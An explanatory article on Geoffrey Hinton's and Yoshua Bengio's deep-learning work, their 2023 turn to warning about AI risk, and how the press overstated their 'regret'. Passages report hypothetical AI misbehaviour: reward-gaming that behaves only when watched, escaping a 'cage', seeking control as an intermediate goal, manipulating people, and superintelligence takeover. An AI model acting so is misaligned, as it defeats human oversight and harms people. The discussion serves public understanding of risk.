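# The public regret of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio over their work on AI

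## What Hinton and Bengio built, and why they came to fear it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped invent deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. Hinton, a Briton who settled in Canada, spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, worked for Google for ten years, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the spring of 2023 both men began to warn that the technology they had helped create could lead to catastrophe. That May the press reported that Hinton, who had just left Google, regretted his life's work, and that Bengio felt "lost" over his. Both disputed the reports, and both later said harsher things about their own part. To judge those statements, readers need to know what the two men built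 and what they believed about its dangers at the time.

### Networks that learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on the total. The network's abilities depend on these weights, which programmers don't set by hand. They write a procedure that adjusts the weights using examples, so the finished system gets its structure from the data. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton stressed that the result is "not something that anybody programmed".

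For decades this was an unpopular way to pursue AI. Most researchers tried to make machines reason by manipulating symbols according to rules. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls assuming, like most people in the field, that a human would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine before it could use language well. Hinton disagreed from the start. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and went to Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, just as his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was giving up on neural networks. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton says he promised to switch to symbolic AI if he could not make his networks work in six months, then asked for another six months each time.

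His fellow students had good reason to think he was wasting his time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot do some very simple things, such as telling whether two inputs are the same. Adding layers removes that limit, but it also makes it hard to work out which weights inside the network should change, and by how much, when the output is wrong.

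Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network influences the output, so that a program can correct the weights to reduce the error. A tiny network might have one input, one middle unit and one output, joined by two weights. If the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, the middle unit holds 1. If the second weight is 3, the output is 3. If the right answer was 5, the output is too low by 2. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by the same amount, because the middle unit holds 1. An equal increase in the first weight raises the output six times as much, because it is multiplied by both the input (2) and the second weight (3). The first weight therefore gets six times the correction. If each correction is one hundredth of the error multiplied by the weight's influence, the second weight rises to 3.02 and the first to 0.62. The output becomes 2 × 0.62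 × 3.02, or about 3.74, which reduces the error from 2 to about 1.26.

Backpropagation is named for the direction of the calculation. The first weight's influence depends on the second, so the program starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function at each unit, because extra layers would add nothing without it, but the calculation follows the same steps for two weights or a trillion. The program repeats these steps over many examples.

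Several researchers had explored backpropagation since the 1960s. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* showing that a network with several layers, trained in this way, develops useful internal features. A network that reads handwriting, for instance, may come to have units that respond to edges or curves, although nobody specified them. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile, Rothman (2023) reports that Hinton never much liked the method and preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network that he had designed with Terrence Sejnowski and hoped resembled the way brains learn. Hinton and his coauthors had conceded in the *Nature* paper that backpropagation was not a plausible model of learning in the brain, but, he told Rothman, "Unfortunately, it just works better."

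### From pictures to language

Backpropagation needed faster computers and far more examples than were available in the 1980s. Hinton told Rothman that if a fast research computer had started running a program in 1985 and never stopped, the best AI hardware of 2023 would catch up with it in less than a second. The examples came partly from ImageNet, a collection of more than fourteen million pictures that a team led by Fei-Fei Li at Stanford sorted by hand into about twenty thousand categories.

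In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an eight-layer network with his help and trained it on pictures from ImageNet. The network received each picture as a grid of numbers and produced a score for each possible label. Backpropagation then adjusted the weights so that the right label would score higher next time. In that year's ImageNet contest the network, now known as AlexNet, failed to put the correct label among its top five guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures. The next best entry failed on about 26 per cent. Neural networks had slightly outperformed older methods at one stage of speech recognition in 2009, but AlexNet's margin was too large to attribute to luck or tuning. Hinton remembers its win as the moment when "the dam broke" and researchers switched to neural networks in large numbers. Google bought the three men's company for 44 million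 dollars, and Hinton went to work there half time in 2013.

Bengio's main contributions were to language. When he began graduate study in 1985, nobody at his university was interested in neural networks, and he learned about them from papers. For his master's thesis he trained a Boltzmann machine to recognise spoken syllables. Hinton, an external reviewer, wrote something like "This should not work", according to Bengio, but the machine worked better than Hinton expected. Bengio told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that he was drawn to the field by the hope that a few simple principles, like laws of physics, could explain intelligence. If a machine can learn what it needs, its designers only have to specify the learning method, which takes a few equations.

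Bengio took the idea of distributed representation from Hinton. A symbol such as "cat" has no meaning in a computer apart from its links to other symbols. A neural network can instead represent "cat" as a long list of numbers that overlaps a good deal with the list for "dog" and hardly at all with the list for "table". In 2000 he presented a network that learned such a list for each word in its vocabulary and used the lists to predict the next word. The network can handle a new sentence because the words in it resemble words that appeared in similar places in its training text. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, descend from this work.

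In 2014 Bengio and his colleagues introduced attention to neural networks for translation. Earlier networks took in a whole French text before producing any English. Bengio points out that a human translator instead keeps her place in the French, looks at the next few words, translates them and moves on. Attention lets a network do something similar. At each step it calculates which parts of the input matter most for the next word and weights them accordingly. Translations improved sharply, and within about two years Google Translate was using the method. In 2017 other researchers published the Transformer, a design that stacks many layers of attention, and large language models such as those in the GPT series run on it. Bengio's work therefore contributed fairly directly to the systems that later frightened him, and so did Hinton's, since those systems are trained with backpropagation.

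The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun, a French computer scientist whose early networks read handwritten digits, does not share the other two men's fears. The press began calling the three men the "godfathers of AI". The label fairly describes their influence, but it leaves out others who contributed to the work, including Rumelhart, Williams, Sejnowski, Li, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and the engineers who made the hardware a billion times faster.

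### What there is to be afraid of

Hinton and Bengio both distinguish misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people with the help of AI, from harm that AI systems might do on their own. As examples of misuse, Hinton mentions in the Nobel Prize interview faked videos that corrupt elections, better cyberattacks, and the design of new viruses, which he expected to become fairly easy. He thinks it "crazy" that companies publish the weights of large models, since anyone can then retrain them for another purpose. Bengio similarly says that a little extra training, with very little data, can turn a harmless system into one that serves a malicious aim.

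Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people cannot stop them. Hinton and Bengio worry most about losing control to a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term.

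Bengio used animals to explain to ACM ByteCast how a machine could come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. An owner who scolds a cat for climbing on the kitchen table will probably teach it to stay off the table only when the owner is in the room. The training rewarded something slightly different from what the owner wanted, and the same can happen with the many AI systems that learn from rewards. The mismatch hardly matters with a cat, but it would with a caged grizzly bear that gets fish when it behaves. While the cage holds, the bear can get fish only by behaving well. Once it can open the cage, it can simply take the fish, and it has a reason to stop anyone from putting it back. Bengio worries that nobody knows how to build a cage that would hold a machine smarter than its keepers.

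Hinton reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. To be useful, a system that carries out tasks must be able to set itself intermediate goals, and more control helps with almost any goal. A capable system might therefore seek control without malice or any particular interest in people.

These arguments about what could happen assume that advanced systems will keep pursuing reward or some other goal in circumstances their makers did not foresee, and that they will be clever enough to get around the safeguards. In 2023 there was little direct evidence for either assumption. The arguments drew support from a general observation, which Hinton has repeated for years, that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones.

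### What they believed before 2023

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, records Hinton's earlier view. It ends with a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton was the keynote speaker. Hinton told Bostrom afterwards that he did not expect AI to arrive for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton dismissed the standard justifications and admitted that he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet".

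Khatchadourian compared this to the attitude of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. Hinton himself does not mention Oppenheimer in the 2015 article. But on 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he used to cite the remark. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forum thread, reproduces the passage, in which Hinton said that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The newspaper added that he no longer did so. The two accounts are consistent, and the earlier one makes it hard to dismiss the later one as a story Hinton made up in hindsight.

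Khatchadourian also asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents. Biology lets a baby do this, but he saw no good track record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He used almost the same words in Stockholm nine years later. By 2015 at the latest, he had the central argument for loss of control and firmly expected political misuse, yet he carried on with his work and felt no urgency. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", which agrees with the date of 2070 from the earlier conversation. He calls himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", although he had thought of the risks before he began to worry about them.

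Bengio's case is similar, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from his own recollection after he had changed his mind. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading and evaluating a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument and thought it deserved attention, but it did not change what he worked on.

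Bengio cared about the effects of AI on society. He had helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and rules against discrimination. But he set the larger danger aside, for reasons common in the field. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries" away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain large benefits long before the danger arrived. He also thought nobody could design safety measures for human-level AI yet, since it would presumably work quite differently from existing systems. He writes that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code should not be in everyone's hands.

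Nearly all of these reasons depend on the first. If human-level AI is close, there are fewer years of safe benefits ahead. The eventual system is also more likely to resemble present ones, in which case safety researchers already have something to work on. Both men had in effect accepted the danger in principle but expected it to arrive after their own working lives, so a shorter timeline was bound to undermine their whole position.

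### The winter of 2022–23

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures, and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning, which he regarded as the main thing missing from deep learning. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed. He decided that top systems had more or less mastered language and could essentially pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He had expected that to take at least a decade, and perhaps several.

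Then, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which reasoned visibly better. Bengio was struck by how little the company seemed to have changed to achieve this. He thought it likely that the design principles were fundamentally the same, and that OpenAI had mostly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Researchers could already forecast how much a network would improve at predicting the next word as its size and training data grew. They had not foreseen that better prediction would produce something like a command of language.

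Bengio had a further reason, which outsiders could not check. For over two years he had been working on a new way of training large networks that he thought might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If scale had brought the field this far, and his unfinished method might take it the rest of the way, "decades to centuries" no longer made sense. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. That left a 10 per cent chance for every other possibility, including arrival after 2043 and no arrival at all. The essay gives no calculation for the estimate, so it is best read as an expert's judgement. That spring he also signed the open letter that called for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had started to read the safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

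ChatGPT affected Hinton as well, although he worked at Google and had seen comparable systems before the public did. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), broadcast a week after the news of his departure from Google, he gave several reasons for changing his mind. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, a test of understanding he had long used privately. He gave ChatGPT a similar test, using a line he had once sent to Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT took it to mean that Fox was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained the allusion to OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. This is rather thin evidence of understanding, as Hinton supplied the decisive hint.

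Another reason was that a system like ChatGPT held thousands of times more common-sense facts than any person, with far fewer connections. Hinton estimated that it had about a trillion, against about 100 trillion in a human brain. This suggested to him that backpropagation is better than the brain at packing information into connections. An obvious objection is that the system was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that a brain uses most of its connections for seeing, moving and staying alive, so counting facts per connection overstates the machine's advantage. Still, the comparison shows that a hundredth of the connections is enough to hold an enormous amount of information.

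### Why copies can learn faster than brains

An argument about sharing finally persuaded him a couple of months before the interview. It starts from a difference between brains and computers that he had known about since he was a student at Cambridge. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams, whom he used to visit there, once remarked that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), a philosophical paper, quotes Hinton's 2022 version of the distinction. In an ordinary computer the weights are numbers that any suitable machine can use, so the knowledge "does not die when the hardware dies". In what he called mortal computation, the weights depend on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, as he believes they do in a brain, and are useless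 anywhere else.

During his last years at Google, Hinton worked on chips that would each learn separately, in a brainlike way, because they might run on thirty watts where a digital system needs a megawatt. Such chips would lack the immortality of digital systems, whose knowledge can be copied to new hardware. In 2022 he recommended accepting that loss to save so much energy. By the spring of 2023 he was considering what digital systems gain from being immortal.

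Suppose 10,000 computers run identical copies of one network. Each copy reads different material, and backpropagation works out how its weights should change. The computers then pool these changes, for example by averaging them, and every copy adopts the result. Each copy has now gained from all 10,000 batches of reading, although it has read only one, and because the copies are identical again, they can repeat the process indefinitely. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be no use in another. They have to pass on what they learn through words and examples. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's own example, that if he learns a lot of quantum mechanics and wants someone else to know it, passing it on is a "long, painful process."

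Bengio took up the argument from a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, and added that speech carries about 39 bits a second, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, a common format, contains 16 trillion bits. Reading them all aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 410 billion seconds, or 13,000 years. A data centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second would transfer them in 40 seconds. Hinton's estimate for speech was higher than Bengio's, at hundreds of bits a second, but even at 300, reading the weights aloud would take about 1,700 years.

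| | Speed | Time to pass on a trillion 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Bengio's figure | 39 bits a second | about 13,000 years |
| Speech, at 300 bits a second | 300 bits a second | about 1,700 years |
| Data-centre link | 400 billion bits a second | 40 seconds |

The example is less conclusive than it looks. It compares copying weights with speech, but people don't teach by telling each other the strengths of their neural connections. A good sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows most of what is needed to understand it. The two bit counts also measure different things. The figure of 39 bits a second is an estimate of the information in speech, while 16 bits per weight is the space a weight takes up on a disk, and much of that space may hold nothing useful. Copying also works only between identical networks. Hinton had devised a method called distillation for passing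 knowledge between different networks, in which one network gives another its estimate of how likely each possible answer is. Distillation resembles human teaching more than copying does.

The speed at which copies share what they learn also has no bearing on what a system will try to do. Copies that pool their learning could know vastly more than any person and still do as people ask. Getting from faster learning to loss of control requires the separate argument about goals and rewards. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion both men drew, that a machine that matched people in its basic abilities would soon surpass them. Bengio writes that once AI works on the same principles as human intelligence, superhuman AI follows automatically, because digital hardware allows exact calculation and fast communication. "Automatically" is too strong, since digital systems still need data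 and a great deal of electricity. But the inference is broadly sound, and it explains why the two men stopped treating human-level AI and superintelligence as separate problems decades apart.

It also overturned what Hinton had assumed for about fifty years, that making computers more like brains would make them better and that the brain was safely ahead in the meantime. Backpropagation, a method unlike the brain's that he had never much liked, now seemed to him the better of the two.

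### The estimates in hindsight

Hinton and Bengio made these forecasts in 2023, about machines that newer ones have since overtaken many times. Hinton told PBS that looking into the future was like looking into fog, with a wall at about five years. He recalled in the Nobel Prize interview that by the end of 2023 he saw a 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. In December 2024, half in jest, he shortened the range to between 4 and 19 years. Bengio had also given a range of 5 to 20 years, but with much more confidence and for the somewhat different target of human-level AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Hinton saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years.

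By December 2026 the strongest AI systems can work for long periods as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for keeping these systems to their makers' intentions are still imperfect. Hinton's old guess of 30 to 50 years now looks badly wrong for a large share of skilled mental work, though not yet for all of it. Bengio's range, counted from 2023, is 2028 to 2043.

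## Hinton leaves Google in May 2023 and is reported to regret his life's work

Hinton had always planned to retire at 75, which he turned in December 2022. He gave Google notice in March 2023, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, but Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, says he resigned in April. On Thursday 27 April he talked with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* noted that there was no word on what they discussed. On Monday 1 May the New York Times announced his departure in an article by Cade Metz, a technology correspondent who had interviewed him.

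The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter to the motive that the article seemed to give him for leaving. He wrote, in a post reproduced by the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário, that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He did not mention regret in the post. Metz's article had included Hinton's good opinion of Google. According to Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, Hinton told the Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology.

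Hinton called his reasons for leaving "complicated". Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, records three. He found technical work harder at his age because it requires remembering many fine details. He thought his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left. He also said that people who work for an organisation censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. He told PBS that this was a matter of honesty, because someone who takes a company's money ought to consider its interests when talking to the press. But when the interviewer asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." He had already told CBS in March, while still at Google, that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that people had to think hard about how to control it.

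Hinton gave a similar account later, telling Zhao (2025) that he was leaving Google anyway and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May 2023. He may have tidied the story in hindsight, but he had also given his age as a reason in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, published that same week. His resignation is weak evidence of remorse, since he retired at about the age he had planned, spoke well of Google and chose a date that suited his warning.

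### The paraphrase, the quotation and the headlines

Metz wrote in his article that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, but the word "regret" comes from Metz's paraphrase. He quoted Hinton as saying "I console myself with the normal excuse", which was that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The quotation gives the paraphrase some support, since people seek consolation for things that trouble them. But Hinton may have been making fun of himself by calling the excuse "normal", and readers can't hear his tone in print. Rothman, who profiled him for the New Yorker later that year, calls him a "mordant raconteur" with a taste for one-line replies.

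Some outlets repeated the paraphrase accurately. Popular Science kept "a part of him", and Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* used "partly regrets". *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes the qualification in the text but not in the headline.

Other outlets soon dropped it. The headline on Prakash's article, which Fortune published on the same day as the Times interview, said Hinton regretted his life's work "because it can be hard to stop" bad actors. Hinton had mentioned bad actors, but the article doesn't quote him giving them as a reason for any regret. The BBC reported that he had announced his resignation in a statement "saying he now regretted his work", though those words came from a journalist's paraphrase of an interview. IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all* also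 said that he regretted his pioneering research on neural networks. By the morning of 2 May, JOE (2023) had reported that he regretted his life's work and that the excuse was his only consolation. Newser said he regretted "what he's done" and compared him to Victor Frankenstein.

The missing words, "a part of him," describe mixed feelings. A person can wish that a technology had turned out differently and still be proud of the science and think the original decision was sound. The shorter version presented Hinton as having repudiated his work, which Metz had not written.

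### Hinton disputes the report

Lazarus arrived at Hinton's house in north London ten minutes after the Times announced his departure, so Hinton's first recorded denial dates from the day of the article, although the Spectator printed the interview in its issue of 6 May. Lazarus asked whether he regretted his lifetime's work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton said, adding what he now called the "standard excuse", that somebody else would have done it. Almost the same sentence had appeared in the Times as his consolation for regret, but he gave it to Lazarus as a reason for having none.

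The second reason Hinton gave Lazarus was that, until very recently, the benefits of the research had looked great and certain, while the risks looked distant and uncertain. Working on it might have turned out to be "unfortunate", he said, but it was "a wise decision at the time". He was judging the decision separately from its result. Some would still call his unhappiness about the result regret, and he explained what he meant by the word only later.

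This defence fits only one of the two dangers Hinton knew about. A takeover by machines had looked uncertain and far off to him, but he had firmly expected political misuse since at least 2015. Lazarus himself notes that Hinton had loathed autonomous weapons and worried about leaders such as Vladimir Putin spreading fake news.

Two days after the Times article, Hinton discussed the subject again at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. According to the questions and answers printed in Computerworld, he said that Metz had pressed him to say he had regrets, and that in the end he had admitted that "maybe" he had "slight regrets". He said he had no real regrets about having done the research.

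Hinton's correction partly confirms the report. By his own account, he did say something about regret to Metz, although only under questioning and with two qualifications. The paraphrase was somewhat too strong. "A part of him" conveys that the regret was limited but omits the "maybe", and "his life's work" sounds grander than anything Hinton remembered conceding. Headlines based on the paraphrase were much further from what he said he had told Metz, and they badly misinformed readers who saw nothing else.

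Press coverage continued to describe Hinton as regretful after the correction. On 8 May Daniel wrote in Fortune that Hinton had "admitted that he regrets much of his work". On 30 May the Times podcast The Daily released Metz's interview with Hinton as *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023), a milder title than most of the headlines. A profile in Time also listed "his regrets over helping bring that technology into existence" among the things he had explained after leaving Google.

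That November Rothman, who had spent four nights at Hinton's island home in Ontario, discussed his profile on the New Yorker's radio programme. He says of Hinton in the transcript, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, "He doesn't regret what he did". Like Metz's line, this is a journalist's summary without a supporting quotation, but it deserves more trust because it agrees with what Hinton had told the Spectator and the conference audience in his own words. David Remnick, the magazine's editor, had called Hinton an "apostate" on the programme. When Chip Scanlan, who annotated the profile for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, asked Rothman whether Hinton was an apostate or an evangelist, Rothman replied that Hinton was trying to be neither. He saw Hinton as a realist describing the situation.

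### What frightened him

Hinton was plainly distressed in May 2023, whatever he felt about his past decisions. He told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. Korn, in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, reports that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" about machines getting control over people. Whistle-blowers usually expose an employer's wrongdoing, but Hinton was praising Google. He was frightened by what AI might do in future, and a person can feel that fear and still think it was reasonable to have worked on AI.

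Hinton warned of several dangers, which news coverage often failed to separate. Allyn (2023), in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, a report for NPR, quotes Hinton saying that machines might "get bad motives and take control". Allyn then says that Hinton mostly means disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. But earlier that month, after discussing fake news in an interview with PBS, Hinton had said that it was "not the main thing I'm talking about", and that the main thing was the risk of a superintelligence taking over. The PBS interview is the best guide to his views that month, because he separated the dangers and discussed what might be done about each.

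| Danger | What worried Hinton | What he thought could be done |
|---|---|---|
| Faked video, voices and images | Voters would be manipulated and nobody would know what was true | Treat unlabelled fakes like counterfeit money, with prison terms of ten years. This would be hard, since some politicians "would like to lose democracy" |
| Lost jobs | The rich would get richer and the poor poorer | He named no specific remedy, and blamed the way society is organised rather than AI |
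| Takeover by a superintelligence | People would lose control, and might eventually disappear | Spend as much on control as on development. Countries should be able to cooperate, but control might prove impossible |

He also described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Putin gave robots the ability to set their own intermediate goals, and the robots decided they needed more power. This combines misuse with loss of control, since a person starts the process and then cannot stop it. At EmTech he added that such systems would not need robot bodies. MIT Sloan quotes him as arguing that an AI that had read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could manipulate people into pulling levers for it.

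Lazarus pressed Hinton for the odds that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton first declined to give a number, then offered what he called a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that with two possibilities and very little understanding one should say 50 per cent. The figure reflects ignorance and depends on how one counts the possibilities, since the same rule would give three outcomes a third each. It would be misleading to compare it with later estimates as if Hinton had worked it out from evidence.

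Hinton was more definite about urgency. In an interview of 5 May, reported in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he compared AI with climate change, both in the harm each might cause and in how well people understood it. He thought AI might be more urgent partly because people know how to deal with climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". That month he also told PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue", but by October he was telling 60 Minutes that machines would eventually become self-aware and leave people the second most intelligent beings on the planet, as Fortune (2023) reported.

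### How hopeful he was

Hinton told PBS that it would be "foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic" about the outcome, although he thought it possible that in a few hundred years there would be no people left. At EmTech he said that he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure there was one. He told the Guardian, "I'm not a policy guy." Fortune (2023) repeated the remark with some disappointment, having expected wise advice from a man with his record.

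He was more hopeful about cooperation on the largest danger than on the smaller ones. China, America and Europe could all gain from using disinformation or autonomous weapons against their rivals, but none of them would want a superintelligence to take power from people. He compared this shared interest to the one that let Cold War enemies work together to avoid a global nuclear war.

His other interviews show a weakness in the comparison. He told Lazarus that there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would not stop if the West did. Countries may all want to avoid a takeover and still want to be ahead until the last moment, especially if nobody knows when that moment will come. His position is coherent if countries cooperate on research into control and compete on everything else, which seems to be what he had in mind. But if a safety method slowed a country down, its interest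 in avoiding a takeover would conflict with its interest in being ahead, and he did not explain how governments would resolve that.

Hinton expected most of the useful work to come from researchers inside the companies, through what he called "lots of little experiments" on systems as they were being built. He said anyone who has written a computer program knows how quickly a test can expose a mistaken belief about how it works. He told PBS that about 99 per cent of the money was going into developing AI and 1 per cent into work on its dangers, and that the split should be closer to half and half. He seems to have meant these figures as a rough contrast, since he gave no source for them. In the U of T News interview *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he said people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, "But maybe not," and invited young researchers to compare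 the number of people improving AI with the number trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could make the most impact.

### Why he did not sign the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By late May it had more than 30,000 signatures, but Hinton had not signed it. This puzzled some interviewers, since he seemed at least as alarmed as many of those who had.

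He told PBS that the letter's request was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful for anyone to give up. He gave the examples of reading medical scans, designing materials for better solar cells, and predicting floods and earthquakes. He also argued in several interviews that if America stopped, China would carry on. He allowed that the letter might be a sensible way to get media attention, but said campaigners should have asked for something feasible, namely equal resources for safety. He was still working for Google when the letter came out, and given what he said about self-censorship, that may be another reason he didn't sign it.

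It is less clear whether he would have wanted a pause if one had been possible. Prakash quotes him from the Times interview saying that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what the letter asked for. Yet he told the BBC in the same week that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", and on 5 May he wrote on Twitter that development should continue with comparable resources for safety. He may have been describing an ideal to the Times and a practical policy to the BBC and on Twitter, but he did not say so at the time.

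By November he had drawn the distinction more clearly. He told Rothman it was "not unreasonable" to think people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been better off without fossil fuels. But he said competition between nations meant they would not give it up, and it was "far too late". Rothman noted that many people in the industry said the technology could not be stopped but then proposed stopping it for six months. He found Hinton's view alarming but "at least consistent".

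Hinton explained this attitude to Rothman by describing how his second and third wives, who both died of cancer, had responded to their illnesses. Rosalind Zalin treated her ovarian cancer with homeopathy, refused an operation at first and stayed convinced she would soon get well. Jacqueline Ford studied the statistics with him before choosing her treatment, and lived for about three years, though her doctors had given her one or two. Hinton called these two responses denial and stoicism, and saw both in reactions to AI. He said everybody's first reaction to AI was to want to stop it, just as everybody's first reaction to cancer is to want to cut it out. He thought people should instead ask how to make AI "not as awful for humanity as it might be".

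The comparison to a tumour works only if AI will advance whatever anyone decides, which is the point in dispute. AI advances because companies and governments keep paying for it. Hinton answered that competition left them no real choice, since anyone who held back would be overtaken. He had used much the same reasoning about his own career when he told Metz that somebody else would have done the work.

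## Bengio is reported to feel lost, and gives his own account

Bengio signed the pause letter that Hinton thought unrealistic. He was among the first few hundred signatories, on 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a blog post from that April, he conceded that there was only a slim hope of the companies slowing down, but thought the letter could start a wider discussion. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

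The post was fairly mild. Bengio wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the more likely danger was what people might do with such tools out of malice or ignorance. He distanced himself from much of the writing on long-termism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, because distant risks are so uncertain and people alive now are suffering tangible harm. He called himself "fundamentally optimistic" that technology could help with humanity's great problems.

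Bengio also gave much darker warnings. Patriquin (2023) quoted him on 17 April as saying that AI could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years if its training continued unregulated. On 3 May, the day Hinton spoke at EmTech, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reports that the main difference was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and Bengio was more of an optimist. Bengio worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. Four weeks later, a headline presented him as being in despair.

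### The headline and the quotation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton signed it. The next day the BBC ran an interview with Bengio under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work".

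Other outlets soon retold the interview. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, and Reynolds, in the Press Association report *‘I feel lost’*, both quote Bengio as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". He added that one had to engage, discuss and encourage others to think. The quotation does not mention his life's work, and Reynolds's headline leaves out the part about keeping going.

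| Version | What it attributes to Bengio |
|---|---|
| BBC headline, 31 May | He feels "lost" over his life's work |
| Quotation from the interview | "You could say I feel lost", followed by the need to keep going |
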